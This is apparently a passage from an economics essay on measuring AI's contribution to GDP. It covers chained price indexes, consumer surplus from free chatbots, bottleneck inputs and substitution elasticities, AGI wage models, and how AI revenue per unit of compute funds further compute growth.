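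The area under the demand curve can still measure AI's contribution here. A competitive company buys AI work until the last piece adds just its own price to the value of what the company makes. Summing along the companies' demand curve then gives the extra final output, provided that their other inputs and the prices of their products stay the same. (If the other inputs become bottlenecks, the curve is steep and the area small, which the next section takes up.)

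A mistake in the price index for AI matters less when businesses buy the AI. If statisticians miss a fall in the price of AI work, they understate the AI provider's real output and overstate the buyer's contribution by the same amount, so total real GDP is still right as long as they measure the buyer's own output correctly. When a household buys a chatbot subscription, nothing offsets the mistake. Korinek and McKelvey's price index for AI inference falls 94 percent a year, and they point out that statistical agencies regard quality-adjusted price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year as outliers. Official figures for households' real AI purchases are therefore probably much too low, though households still spend little on AI.

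Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, also track AI hardware through GDP. Data center construction and equipment count as investment in the year of purchase, but GDP excludes imports, and much of the hardware comes from abroad. The 2025 boom therefore added less to American GDP than to headline investment. The same data centers add to GDP again later, when they sell services to final users at home and abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues expect those sales to be about as large as the original investment. A modeller who counts both has to record each in the year it occurs and subtract the imports.

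Evidence that businesses pass the gains from AI on to customers is only starting to appear. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to infer its effect by comparing industries. In a second paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, they find that greater use of AI is associated with lower prices for an industry's customers, partly because the industry spends less on labor and materials. Industries that use a lot of AI also differ in other ways, so AI may not be the cause.

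### An upper bound for the United States

Korinek and McKelvey estimate the most that growth in AI output could have added to American GDP. If all the quality improvement they measure had passed directly into final output, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

That condition is demanding because AI work that scores better on a benchmark would have to improve the final product just as much. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that economists have a poor understanding of how AI work turns into final goods. They also note that people use overpowered models for simple tasks and use AI where it helps only marginally.

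The weights matter here too. The AI spending and production totals behind their estimate roughly reproduce the 2 and 4 points, taking US GDP as about $28 trillion in 2023, $29 trillion in 2024 and $31 trillion in 2025:

| Weights | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year's prices | 3 | 7 |
| Same year's prices | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fisher index, one step a year | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Chained index, updated continuously | 0.7 | 1.5 |

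The last row shows the result if AI spending and output each grew at a steady percentage rate through the year. It is less than half of the published bound, even though it still assumes that everything passes into final output. A one-step annual index exaggerates the contribution of anything that grows 24-fold in a year, for the reason given in the data center example. So even 2 and 4 points look too high as upper bounds, unless prices fell mostly at the end of each year or AI's true share of spending was larger than these totals imply.

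### Free services and GDP-B

A free chatbot has a price of zero, so it has no weight in real GDP however much people use it. If households stop paying for reviews and use a free AI service instead, measured output falls, because the decline in paid reviews has a positive weight while the growth in free ones has none.

Advertising revenue does not measure how much people value a free service, because advertisers pay for the number of people who see an ad, not for how much those people enjoy the service. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) makes this point and proposes an alternative measure, also called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which adds an estimate of what free and new goods are worth to consumers. In theory this requires a reservation price, the price at which a person would stop using the good. In practice the researchers offer people money to give it up. They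 estimate that including Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in American consumers' welfare from 2004 to 2017.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, apply the same approach to chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refuse at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user. In March 2026 that came to $124.50 a month. With 115 million users, the yearly total was

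$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion

The researchers compare this $172 billion with an estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid for such tools in 2025. That figure is consumer surplus, the value to users beyond what they pay, because a person who gives up a subscription also saves its price.

Valuations vary widely around the average. Half of the users would have accepted about $11 a month, so a minority with high valuations accounts for most of the total. Twelve percent refused even $500, and the calculation counts no value above that amount, which makes the estimate too low. Other factors could push it too high, since nobody actually had to give anything up, and almost half of the respondents use AI at work, so some of their answers may reflect output that GDP already includes.

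Calculating growth requires the change in surplus rather than its level. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. The $67 billion increase is about 0.2 percent of American GDP, which is a noticeable omission from one year's growth but far too little to make growth explosive. Most of the early increase came from higher valuations per user. Between March and July 2026, those valuations fell slightly, and the surplus grew only because more people used AI.

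### Does GDP mostly track the goods that changed least?

Free goods are one reason real GDP growth can look slow during a technological revolution. In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave another reason, which also applies to paid goods. Real GDP in the United States had grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though the electronics on an ordinary desk would have cost many lifetimes' income back then, if anyone could have built them.

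In Wentworth's example, people buy three apples and three units of brass at $1 each. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and they buy 15 units of brass and still three apples. Output has tripled at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but has risen only 36 percent at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50. If statisticians value all years at recent prices, goods that have become cheap get almost no weight. Wentworth concluded that real GDP mostly tracks production of the goods that technology has revolutionized least. A smooth GDP curve would then be very weak evidence that AI's effects will also arrive smoothly.

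The most direct reply is that American statisticians no longer use a single year's prices. BEA switched to chaining in 1996. Wentworth acknowledged this but thought his conclusion still held over long periods. Chaining makes a large difference in his own example, where growth is about 100 percent with a Fisher index and 95 percent with continuous updating along a constant-elasticity curve. Brass was half of spending when the boom began, and chaining keeps its weight close to half for most of the boom.

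Critics also objected that the size of a price fall doesn't measure its importance. One gave the example of wine from 2058, which nobody can buy today at any price but which will be cheap in 2059. Its price will have fallen by an infinite factor, but the fall will have little economic importance. A good deserves a large weight if people still want a lot more of it as it gets cheaper. In the apples and brass example, the elasticity of demand for brass is 0.7, so its share of spending shrinks as its price falls. If people had bought 60 units of brass at 10 cents each instead of 15 units, brass would have grown from half of spending to two thirds and dominated GDP.

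Computer chips are the obvious historical test. Korinek and McKelvey describe decades in which the quality-adjusted output of semiconductors grew enormously while their share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable. Because that share was stable, chips kept about the same weight in chained growth. Official price indexes understated how fast chip prices fell, but that is an error in measuring quantities, which a better index would correct.

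Wentworth's claim holds best for inelastic demand and very large changes, as when compute triples every year and the elasticity is 0.5.

### Faster progress and slower growth

Chaining does not remove a deeper difficulty. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP is sure to track prosperity only if people's preferences are common and homothetic. Common preferences mean that everyone ranks combinations of goods in the same way. Preferences are homothetic if a person who prefers one basket of goods to another would still prefer it if both baskets were twice as big, or any other multiple. A utility function, which assigns a number to each basket, can represent them in such a way that

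U(kx) = kU(x)

where x is a basket and k is any positive number. People with these preferences divide their budgets in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor.

Under both conditions, real consumption grows at exactly the same rate as U. Prices reflect how much one more unit of each good adds to U, so the spending shares are the right weights. The order of changes doesn't affect the index's final level. If apples double one year and brass doubles in another, the index ends up the same whichever doubles first.

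Actual preferences meet neither condition. The share of budget spent on food falls from nearly everything for a starving person to almost nothing for a billionaire. Growth in one good can then change the weight of another, and the final value of the index depends on the path the economy took.

#### Food and string quartets

In Trammell's example, an economy at first produces only food, and the quantity grows 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Performances grow by only 1 percent a year once they are common. There is a limit to how much satisfaction a person can get from either good, so as food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on music. When music takes 60 percent of spending, real growth is

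0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 percent

and it eventually falls toward 1 percent. Yet people have just as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music besides.

If the quartets then disappear, real GDP falls further, because the quantity of a good with a large weight is shrinking. People again have only food, in the same quantity as if nobody had ever invented the quartet, but real GDP is lower than it would have been without the invention.

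A GDP-B survey would not fix this problem, which comes from the changing weights. Surveys can supply the missing value when a new good arrives free or at a low price, but the quartets start out so expensive that people buy almost none, so no value is missing.

#### Every good explodes and growth stays at 400 percent

Trammell's more extreme model has an endless line of numbered goods. Technology has made every good up to number t free and unlimited by time t. Higher-numbered goods still cost something, and productivity in making them rises faster and faster until they too become free. A person gets utility of 1 − e^(−x) from a quantity x of each good, so no single good can provide more than 1 unit of utility.

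People therefore spend their money only on goods that will become free within a year. Let i be the number of years left. With the budget Trammell chooses, they buy −ln(i) of each such good, its quantity grows at a rate of −1/(i ln i), and spending is spread along the line with density −4i ln(i). Multiplying growth by spending gives 4 for every good:

| Years until free | Quantity | Growth per year | Spending density | Growth × spending |
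|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1,055% | 0.38 | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 434% | 0.92 | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2,171% | 0.18 | 400% |

Real growth, added up over the whole year, is 400 percent at every date. Each good's output goes to infinity, but its share of spending reaches zero at the same moment, and by then people have moved on to goods that are still scarce. Trammell compares this with books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

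#### How likely is it?

These examples show that rapid technological progress and steady measured growth can go together. Whether they will depends on whether new goods grow more slowly than old ones, and many recent inventions, including semiconductors, grew faster. Trammell offers two reasons to expect new goods to grow slowly. A larger variety of goods spreads research effort more thinly, and producers who learn by doing may improve slowly while a good is still expensive and rare.

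Both reasons are plausible, but neither is quantified. Trammell also takes seriously the argument that robots that can build more robots would make GDP grow explosively, and thinks the odds are about even that real growth will peak at more than ten times its current rate.

Trammell accepts that GDP is informative about the world as it is. People are nearly always better off in countries with higher GDP than in poorer countries at the same time, in good years than in bad ones, and in later centuries than in earlier ones. But GDP growth is a less reliable guide to which possible future is better. Suppose food output grows at 5 percent a year, output of the next good to appear grows at half that rate, the one after at a third, and so on. A world that invents ten goods ends up growing at 0.5 percent a year and a world that invents only food grows at 5 percent, but the first world is better to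 live in.

### When chained growth is the right answer

If output is valued at a fixed set of old prices, an explosion in the quantity of any good counts as an explosion in output. Trammell gives the example of the oceans turning into orange juice. Valued at this year's supermarket price, the juice would exceed everything else people have ever made, but Trammell observes that this would be a weird world of free orange juice, not an economy that had meaningfully exploded.

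The same objection applies to valuing today's electronics at the prices they would have fetched in 1960. A rich buyer might then have paid the price of several houses for one smartphone, but no seller could have found a hundred million buyers at that price. In the data center example with an elasticity of 0.5, valuing the extra reviews at old prices gives ten times what they are worth to their buyers.

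Chained growth is a good measure of AI's contribution when AI takes a small share of spending, the goods on sale change little between periods, and the modeller updates the weights often. Under these conditions, it comes close to the area under the demand curve. Over a short enough period, this works even if preferences are not homothetic, because current prices show what people would give up for a little more of each good. Problems build up when someone chains many periods and treats the total as a measure of how much better off people have become.

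Many growth models avoid the difficulty by assuming a single final good, or by combining several goods with a homothetic formula and giving everyone the same preferences. Real output is then well defined, and a chained index calculated from the model's prices and quantities will reproduce it. But these models cannot show people shifting their budgets from older goods to AI-made ones as they get richer, so a model's builder has to defend that omission before presenting its growth rate as a forecast of measured GDP growth.

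## Following both measures through a whole economy

So far a demand curve has represented the rest of the economy. Its elasticity was an assumption, and it could not show who gains when AI revenue falls. Both the elasticity and who gains can be derived from a production function, which gives the total output that each combination of inputs can produce.

### Two inputs and the price of AI work

Let Y be the economy's output of final goods and X its AI output. Z is the scarce input that AI output has to work with, such as hands-on human work, energy and materials. A standard way to combine them is

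Y = [b · X^((s−1)/s) + (1 − b) · Z^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

The weight *b* lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much of production relies on AI output. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *s* is near zero, the economy needs X and Z in fixed proportions, as a taxi needs a driver. When *s* is very large, either input can readily replace the other.

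In a competitive market, buyers pay for a unit of X what the last unit adds to output, its marginal product:

p = b · (Y/X)^(1/s)

Y consists of final goods, so this is already a price in consumption goods. AI's share of income is

σ = pX/Y = b · (X/Y)^((s−1)/s)

and the owners of Z receive the rest. The elasticity of demand for AI output now follows from the production function. If Z does not change, it is

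e = s / (1 − σ)

While AI's share of income is small, *e* is close to *s*, and the constant-elasticity formulas are a good approximation. They fail when that share is large.

In the examples below, b is 0.5, Z is 1 and each unit of compute does one unit of work a year. X therefore equals C, and revenue per unit of compute (*r*) equals the price. AI starts with half of all income, which is far from today's economy but keeps the arithmetic simple.

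### When AI output is a poor substitute

With *s* at 0.5, the production function simplifies to Y = 2XZ/(X + Z).

| AI output | Total output | Revenue per unit of compute | AI revenue | AI share of income | Income of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.0165 | 0.165 | 9% | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 1% | 1.96 |

A unit of compute does as much work in the last row as in the first, but it earns about 1/2,550 as much. Total output nearly doubles, while AI revenue falls by 96 percent. Z has become the bottleneck, so output can never exceed 2 unless Z increases. Starting from the last row, doubling AI output would raise total output by only half a percent, while doubling Z would nearly double it, to 3.92.

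The shortcut is inaccurate at the start of this table. The elasticity of demand is 1 in the first row, 0.55 in the second and 0.505 in the third. Using 0.5 throughout would give revenue of 0.05 after the first tenfold increase, less than a third of the true figure.

The income that AI loses goes to the owners of Z. Between the first row and the second, AI revenue drops by 0.33 and total output rises by 0.82, so Z's owners gain 1.15. If the scarce input is the labor of nurses and electricians, their wages rise. If it is power or land, the money goes to utilities and landowners, and workers may see little of it.

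Workers can also move between sectors. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a similar model with a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which covers everything people can do remotely. As AI takes over the remote tasks, displaced workers crowd into physical ones. In the baseline simulation, wages first rise and then fall, because the crowding eventually outweighs the gain in output. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off, without falling. Investment in physical capital also supports wages, because it gives the displaced workers more to work with.

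### When AI output is a good substitute

With *s* at 2, the same tenfold increases have very different effects:

| AI output | Total output | Revenue per unit of compute | AI revenue | AI share of income | Income of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 76% | 1.04 |
| 100 | 30.25 | 0.275 | 27.5 | 91% | 2.75 |

Revenue per unit of compute falls by less than half and settles at 0.25. By then AI output does most of what Z used to do, so each additional unit adds nearly the same amount to total output. When *s* is 1, AI's share of income stays at half, total output rises from 1 to 3.16 to 10, and revenue per unit of compute falls from 0.5 to 0.16 to 0.05.

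The owners of Z also become richer in this case, although their share of income falls to 9 percent. Their gain depends on the model having only two inputs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) adds ordinary capital, and in that model more AI lowers wages if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor exceeds about 3.

### Weak links

In both tables the scarce input remains scarce. Over time, though, AI may learn to do some of what Z does, which shifts weight from Z to X. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this process in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They divide production into many tasks. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so the cheaper one does it. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3, so the tasks with the lowest output, which they call weak links, limit the output of the whole economy.

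Their simplest result shows how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − σ))^(s/(1−s))

Here σ is the share of income that those tasks had before. In the *s* = 0.5 economy, σ is one half, so the formula gives the ceiling of 2. For software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a gain of 2 percent. For all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, the gain is about 18 percent if *s* is 0.3, 50 percent if it is 0.5, and more than 200 percent if it is 0.75.

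The assumption that nothing else changed matters a great deal for the cognitive case, because it leaves the displaced workers idle. If they instead move into the remaining human tasks and are as good at them as the people already there, the labor in those tasks doubles. With *s* at 0.3, output then rises by about 48 percent instead of 18, which is still a small gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

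Jones and Tonetti's full model lets automation spread and also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. They run it with two sets of historical figures:

| | Machines improve as in American business overall | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people in yearly productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | Nearly 10 percent a year by 2040 |
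| Later path | Depends on whether some tasks always need people | Explodes before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first case, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than they would be if growth stayed constant. Growth accelerates slowly in both cases because, after each task is automated, the remaining tasks still limit output.

The historical half of the paper supports the emphasis on spreading automation to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. But the estimate rests on a measurement they call heroic, in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's tasks and judge how far firms had automated them in each period. If the true rate of automation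 was half the rate the tool reported, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, a figure apparently taken from a later version of their work. The blogger expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30 percent as a result. The two sides disagree about how quickly tasks move from people to machines, and they could still disagree if both accepted an elasticity of 0.3.

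### Restrepo's economy with AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the end point of automation in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with compute at some finite cost, including physical work, since computers can control machines. The cost may be so high that nobody uses compute for the work. Restrepo also assumes that compute grows without limit.

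For each kind of work, the amount done is

human work + compute assigned to it / k

where k is the number of units of compute needed to do one unit of that work, the inverse of *a*. Restrepo then separates two kinds of work. Work is a *bottleneck* if output cannot grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows without limit or its value does. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays bounded, as may be true of crafts or hospitality.

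This is a broader notion of a bottleneck than an elasticity below one. Z would count as a bottleneck even in the *s* = 2 economy, where both output and the price of Z grow without limit.

#### Why output becomes additive

Compute eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, the value of that work would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until it exceeded the value of the k units of compute that could do it instead. Owners of compute would then switch some of it over. Restrepo argues that AI and people need not specialize as trading countries do, because when one trading partner is large enough, it is efficient for it to produce both goods.

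Once compute does some of every bottleneck, a person who does one unit of work frees k units of compute for use elsewhere. The economy can therefore count its workers as extra compute. With constant returns to scale, output is proportional to the combined total:

Y = A · (C + H) + N

H is the compute it would take to replace the people who work alongside AI, N is the contribution of people in supplementary jobs, and A is a positive constant. Before AGI, a shortage of people could limit how much compute contributed. After AGI, another unit of compute adds A to output regardless of how many people there are. Output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, and each unit of compute earns A, which is the *r* of the earlier sections.

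Suppose, for example, that Z in the *s* = 0.5 economy is physical work, which people do at first, and that computer-controlled machines can also do it, using 100 units of compute for each unit of work.

| Compute | Output, people only | r | Wage | Output, machines allowed | r | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.0165 | 1.65 | 1.82 | 0.0165 | 1.65 |
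| 100 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 1.96 | 3.31 | 0.0165 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.000002 | 2.00 | 18.2 | 0.0165 | 1.65 |

At 10 units of compute, the wage reaches 100 times what a unit of compute earns, so using machines becomes worthwhile. From there on, output is 0.0165 × (C + 100), revenue per unit of compute stops falling, and the wage stops rising.

#### A floor for compute and a ceiling for wages

No employer will pay a person more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job. Wages therefore cannot exceed A times k for the most compute-intensive work a person can do. They stay positive as long as compute has other uses. People in supplementary jobs earn less than that ceiling, because otherwise compute would replace them too.

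With wages capped and output growing, labor's share of income approaches zero. In the example, it falls from 91 percent at 10 units of compute to 9 percent at 1,000. How long this would really take is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of the computers. If compute tripled every year, the computers would catch up in 10 to 15 years, but AI may not need as many operations as a brain.

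Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. Some of them could always form a separate zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so their work cannot be worth less in the economy with AGI. The proof assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce, so the result may not hold if the zone has to compete with data centers for land and energy. Even if it holds, particular groups of workers can earn less than before.

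The floor for compute is positive but may be very low. If physical work takes 10,000 units of compute instead of 100, *r* falls to 0.0002 before it levels off. Restrepo also takes the growth of compute as given, so his result does not show that anyone could afford to keep buying it at that level of revenue.

### Physical work that stays with people

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes the assumption about physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, are often much harder for machines than mathematics. Bara adds the possibility that Restrepo's k is infinite for some physical bottlenecks, or that compute stops growing before it can automate them. The paper presents different compute requirements for cognitive and physical tasks as its extension, but k already varies by task in Restrepo's model.

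If k is infinite, compute never gets the chance to do that work, and Restrepo's floor disappears. Bara assumes an elasticity of one between cognitive and physical work. If physical work receives a share β of income, labor keeps that share forever, and output grows at

(1 − β) × growth of compute + β × growth of effective labor

If β is one half and labor doesn't grow, tripling compute raises output by 73 percent and cuts revenue per unit of compute by 42 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth would stop and labor would end up with almost all income, as in the people-only columns of the table above.

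In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. These dates are unreliable because the example seems to treat a figure for operations per second as operations per year. Correcting that alone would reduce the 92 years to about six.

### What is known about substitution

Whether revenue per unit of compute collapses or levels off therefore depends on whether and how soon anything can replace the inputs that stay scarce. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' growth forecasts to this question. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

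Some economists have begun to estimate *s* for AI itself, but others still use a value estimated for older technology or assume one. Kording and Marinescu use an estimate for capital and labor in manufacturing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that such estimates are for traditional capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* uses a baseline value of 2.

Software is probably the closest precedent, and the evidence on it conflicts. Two unrelated papers share the title *Is Software Eating the World?*. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate elasticities from nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, while Aum and Shin use data on Korean companies.

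| Source | Inputs | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Studies cited by Jones and Tonetti | Capital and labor | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Capital and labor | 0.54 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Computers, communications equipment and software, against all other inputs | 0.82 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Software, against all other inputs | 0.39 |
| Aum and Shin | Equipment and labor | 0.6 |
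| Aum and Shin | Software and labor | 1.6 |

One of the two software estimates measures how easily software substitutes for all other inputs, and the other measures how easily it substitutes for labor alone. Software could replace clerks quite easily and still be a poor substitute for buildings and machinery. The Korean figure is more relevant if Z is mostly human work, but it uses data from only one country.

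Jones and Tonetti find that although computers became vastly cheaper and more numerous after 2000, their share of American business income fell from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as an elasticity below one would predict. But Bontadini and colleagues find that the share going to software capital has risen sharply since 2017, mostly within the software industry. Neither trend is enough to determine *s*. A rising share could mean that software substitutes well for other inputs, or that it has taken on new tasks, which raises *b*. The same problem arises in separating the elasticity of demand from growth in demand.

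A modeller also has to match *s* to the structure of the model. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for the same tasks and also automate more tasks. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor include both responses, which is why Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks. A model that explicitly moves tasks from people to AI should use a low value, such as 0.3 or the 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti used in their January 2026 slides, because a high *s* would count automation twice. A model with fixed weights needs a higher value, perhaps above 1 over several decades.

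### When AI competes with wages

Korinek and McKelvey suggest that the price of AI work may stop falling so quickly, or even rise, once AI becomes broadly useful. New models now compete mainly with older models, which soon become much cheaper. Later models may compete mainly with people, whose wages do not fall by 90 percent a year.

Suppose people do 100 million hours of some kind of work a year at $50 an hour, and AI becomes able to do it equally well. At first, the available compute can do only 1 million hours of it. Buyers will pay up to $50 for each of those hours, because the alternative is to hire a person. More AI output replaces workers without lowering the price much, provided the workers can earn about $50 an hour elsewhere. If software triples the work each chip does in a year, revenue per chip also triples.

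This lasts only while compute is scarce. If compute and software efficiency each triple every year, AI output grows ninefold a year and can cover all 100 million hours in just over two years. After that, AI companies compete with one another again and the price falls. The wage therefore limits how high the price of AI work can go, but does not by itself keep the price from falling.

Restrepo's model allows for an actual reversal. The value of compute falls smoothly to the floor if compute is the limiting factor, but if algorithms are, it can jump each time AI becomes able to do a new kind of work. In the people-only economy with 100 units of compute, each unit earns 0.0002. If someone then finds a way to do physical work for 100 units of compute, revenue per unit jumps 84-fold to 0.0165, and wages drop from 1.96 to 1.65.

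The price of AI work can also level off permanently. Once compute does some of the work in every bottleneck, final goods consist almost entirely of AI work. If software then improves equally at all tasks, AI work and final goods become cheaper together, so *p*, the price of AI work relative to final goods, stays constant. Each unit of compute does more, so *r* rises. If software instead improves only at cognitive tasks, the price of cognitive work keeps falling.

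The evidence from 2026 supports the suggestion more for compute than for AI work. Chip rents rose, as they should if customers use scarce compute to replace expensive labor, although a shortage caused by training or investors' enthusiasm would also raise them. Token prices kept falling. Using the launch prices of leading models, Bontadini and colleagues estimate that prices adjusted for capability fell 38.5 percent a year between March 2023 and March 2026. Korinek and McKelvey estimate a much faster fall, 94 percent a year, but they track the cheapest model at each level of performance. The gap between the two estimates therefore does not show a slowdown, and Korinek and McKelvey find that prices fell faster after April 2024.

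Much AI work may not compete with paid human work. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* describes work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as a literature review before every project once a review costs $2 instead of $2,000. It reports anecdotal signs that such work makes up a large part of current spending on tokens. A customer who orders one of these reviews at $2 would not order it at $2,000, so a researcher's wage does not support its price.

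## Working out how much new compute the revenue buys

AI companies can still expand quickly when each unit of compute earns less money, as long as new compute has become cheaper too. The reinvestment loop therefore depends on revenue per unit of compute (*r*) divided by the cost of new compute (*q*).

### The growth equation

Suppose AI companies spend a share *i* of their revenue on new compute and have no other source of funds. Their revenue is rC, so each year they buy irC/q new units. Meanwhile a fraction *d* of the existing stock wears out. Dividing the net addition by C gives

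growth of compute = i × r/q − d

Here is the equation with half of revenue going to new compute and depreciation of 10 percent a year:

| | r | q | r/q | Growth of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Revenue per unit halves | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Cost of new compute halves too | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 15% |

Halving revenue cuts growth by five sixths, because depreciation subtracts the same 10 percentage points regardless of revenue. If the cost also halves, growth returns to its original rate. A forecast that revenue per chip will collapse is therefore of little use for predicting the growth of compute without a forecast of *q*.

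### Falling prices with a fixed cost of compute

The least favorable case for growth is one where compute costs the same forever and every new chip pushes down the price of AI work. Let g be the growth rate at the start, before depreciation, and measure C as a multiple of its starting level. If the elasticity of demand (*e*) is constant, and the size of demand (D), output per unit (*a*), *q* and *i* do not change, revenue per unit is proportional to C^(−1/e). The growth rate before depreciation is then g × C^(−1/e), and solving for C gives

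C = (1 + gt/e)^e

where t is the number of years. After a while the 1 hardly matters, and compute grows like t^e instead of exponentially. With an elasticity of 1 that is a straight line, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it is a square root.

With depreciation, compute eventually levels off at (g/d)^e times the starting stock, where revenue just pays to replace the chips that wear out. The table uses the starting values from the example, so g is 25 percent and d is 10 percent.

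| Elasticity | After 20 years, no depreciation | After 40 years, no depreciation | After 20 years, with depreciation | Ceiling with depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Infinite | 148 | 22,000 | 20 | None |

The last row shows the result of holding *r* constant. Over 40 years without depreciation, it differs from the result for an elasticity of 2 by a factor of about 600.

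In practice D, *a* and *q* all move, and steady growth is possible if they move fast enough. Keeping r/q constant requires

growth multiple of C = (multiple of D) × (multiple of a)^(e−1) × (factor by which q falls)^e

Only *r*/*q* has to stay constant, so *r* can fall as compute gets cheaper. The earlier calculation kept *r* constant while compute and software efficiency each tripled every year, which required demand to grow 5.2-fold a year with an elasticity of 0.5 and threefold with an elasticity of 1. If better hardware also cuts the price of an H100-equivalent by a factor of 1.5 each year, demand has to grow only 4.2-fold and twofold, respectively. With an elasticity of 2, demand could shrink by more than half each year without *r*/*q* falling.

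### When AI work helps to build the chips

Part of the cost of a chip pays for cognitive work, such as circuit design, factory scheduling and the engineering of the machines that print the circuits. If AI can do that work, a fall in the price of AI work (*p*) also makes new compute cheaper.

Let *h* be the share of cognitive work in the cost of compute, counted through the whole supply chain. If that share stays constant and nothing else in the cost changes, *q* is proportional to p^h. With *a* fixed, *r* is proportional to *p*, so r/q is proportional to p^(1−h). After a tenfold fall in the price of AI work:

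| Share of cognitive work in the cost of compute | Fall in q | Fall in r/q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.9 | 7.9-fold | 1.26-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | None |

In the last row price drops out altogether. If building a unit of compute takes m units of cognitive work and nothing else, q is mp, r is pa, and

growth of compute = i × a/m − d

Suppose a chip does 10,000 hours of work a year and building another takes 20,000 hours. The ratio a/m is 0.5 whether an hour of work sells for $100 or for a cent, so the growth rate depends only on physical productivity.

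When the share h is between 0 and 1, *e* becomes e/(1 − h) in the formulas for a fixed q. With an elasticity of 0.5, compute grows as if the elasticity were 1 when the share is 0.5, and as if it were 5 when the share is 0.9. The share of 0.9 raises the ceiling from 1.6 times the starting stock to 98 times.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the other inputs do not become more expensive. In the bottleneck economy of the previous section, where the elasticity of substitution was 0.5, a tenfold rise in AI output cut the price of AI work 30-fold but made the scarce input 3.3 times as expensive. If compute is half cognitive work and half that scarce input, r/q falls 10-fold. Holding the price of the scarce input constant would give a fall of only 5.5-fold.

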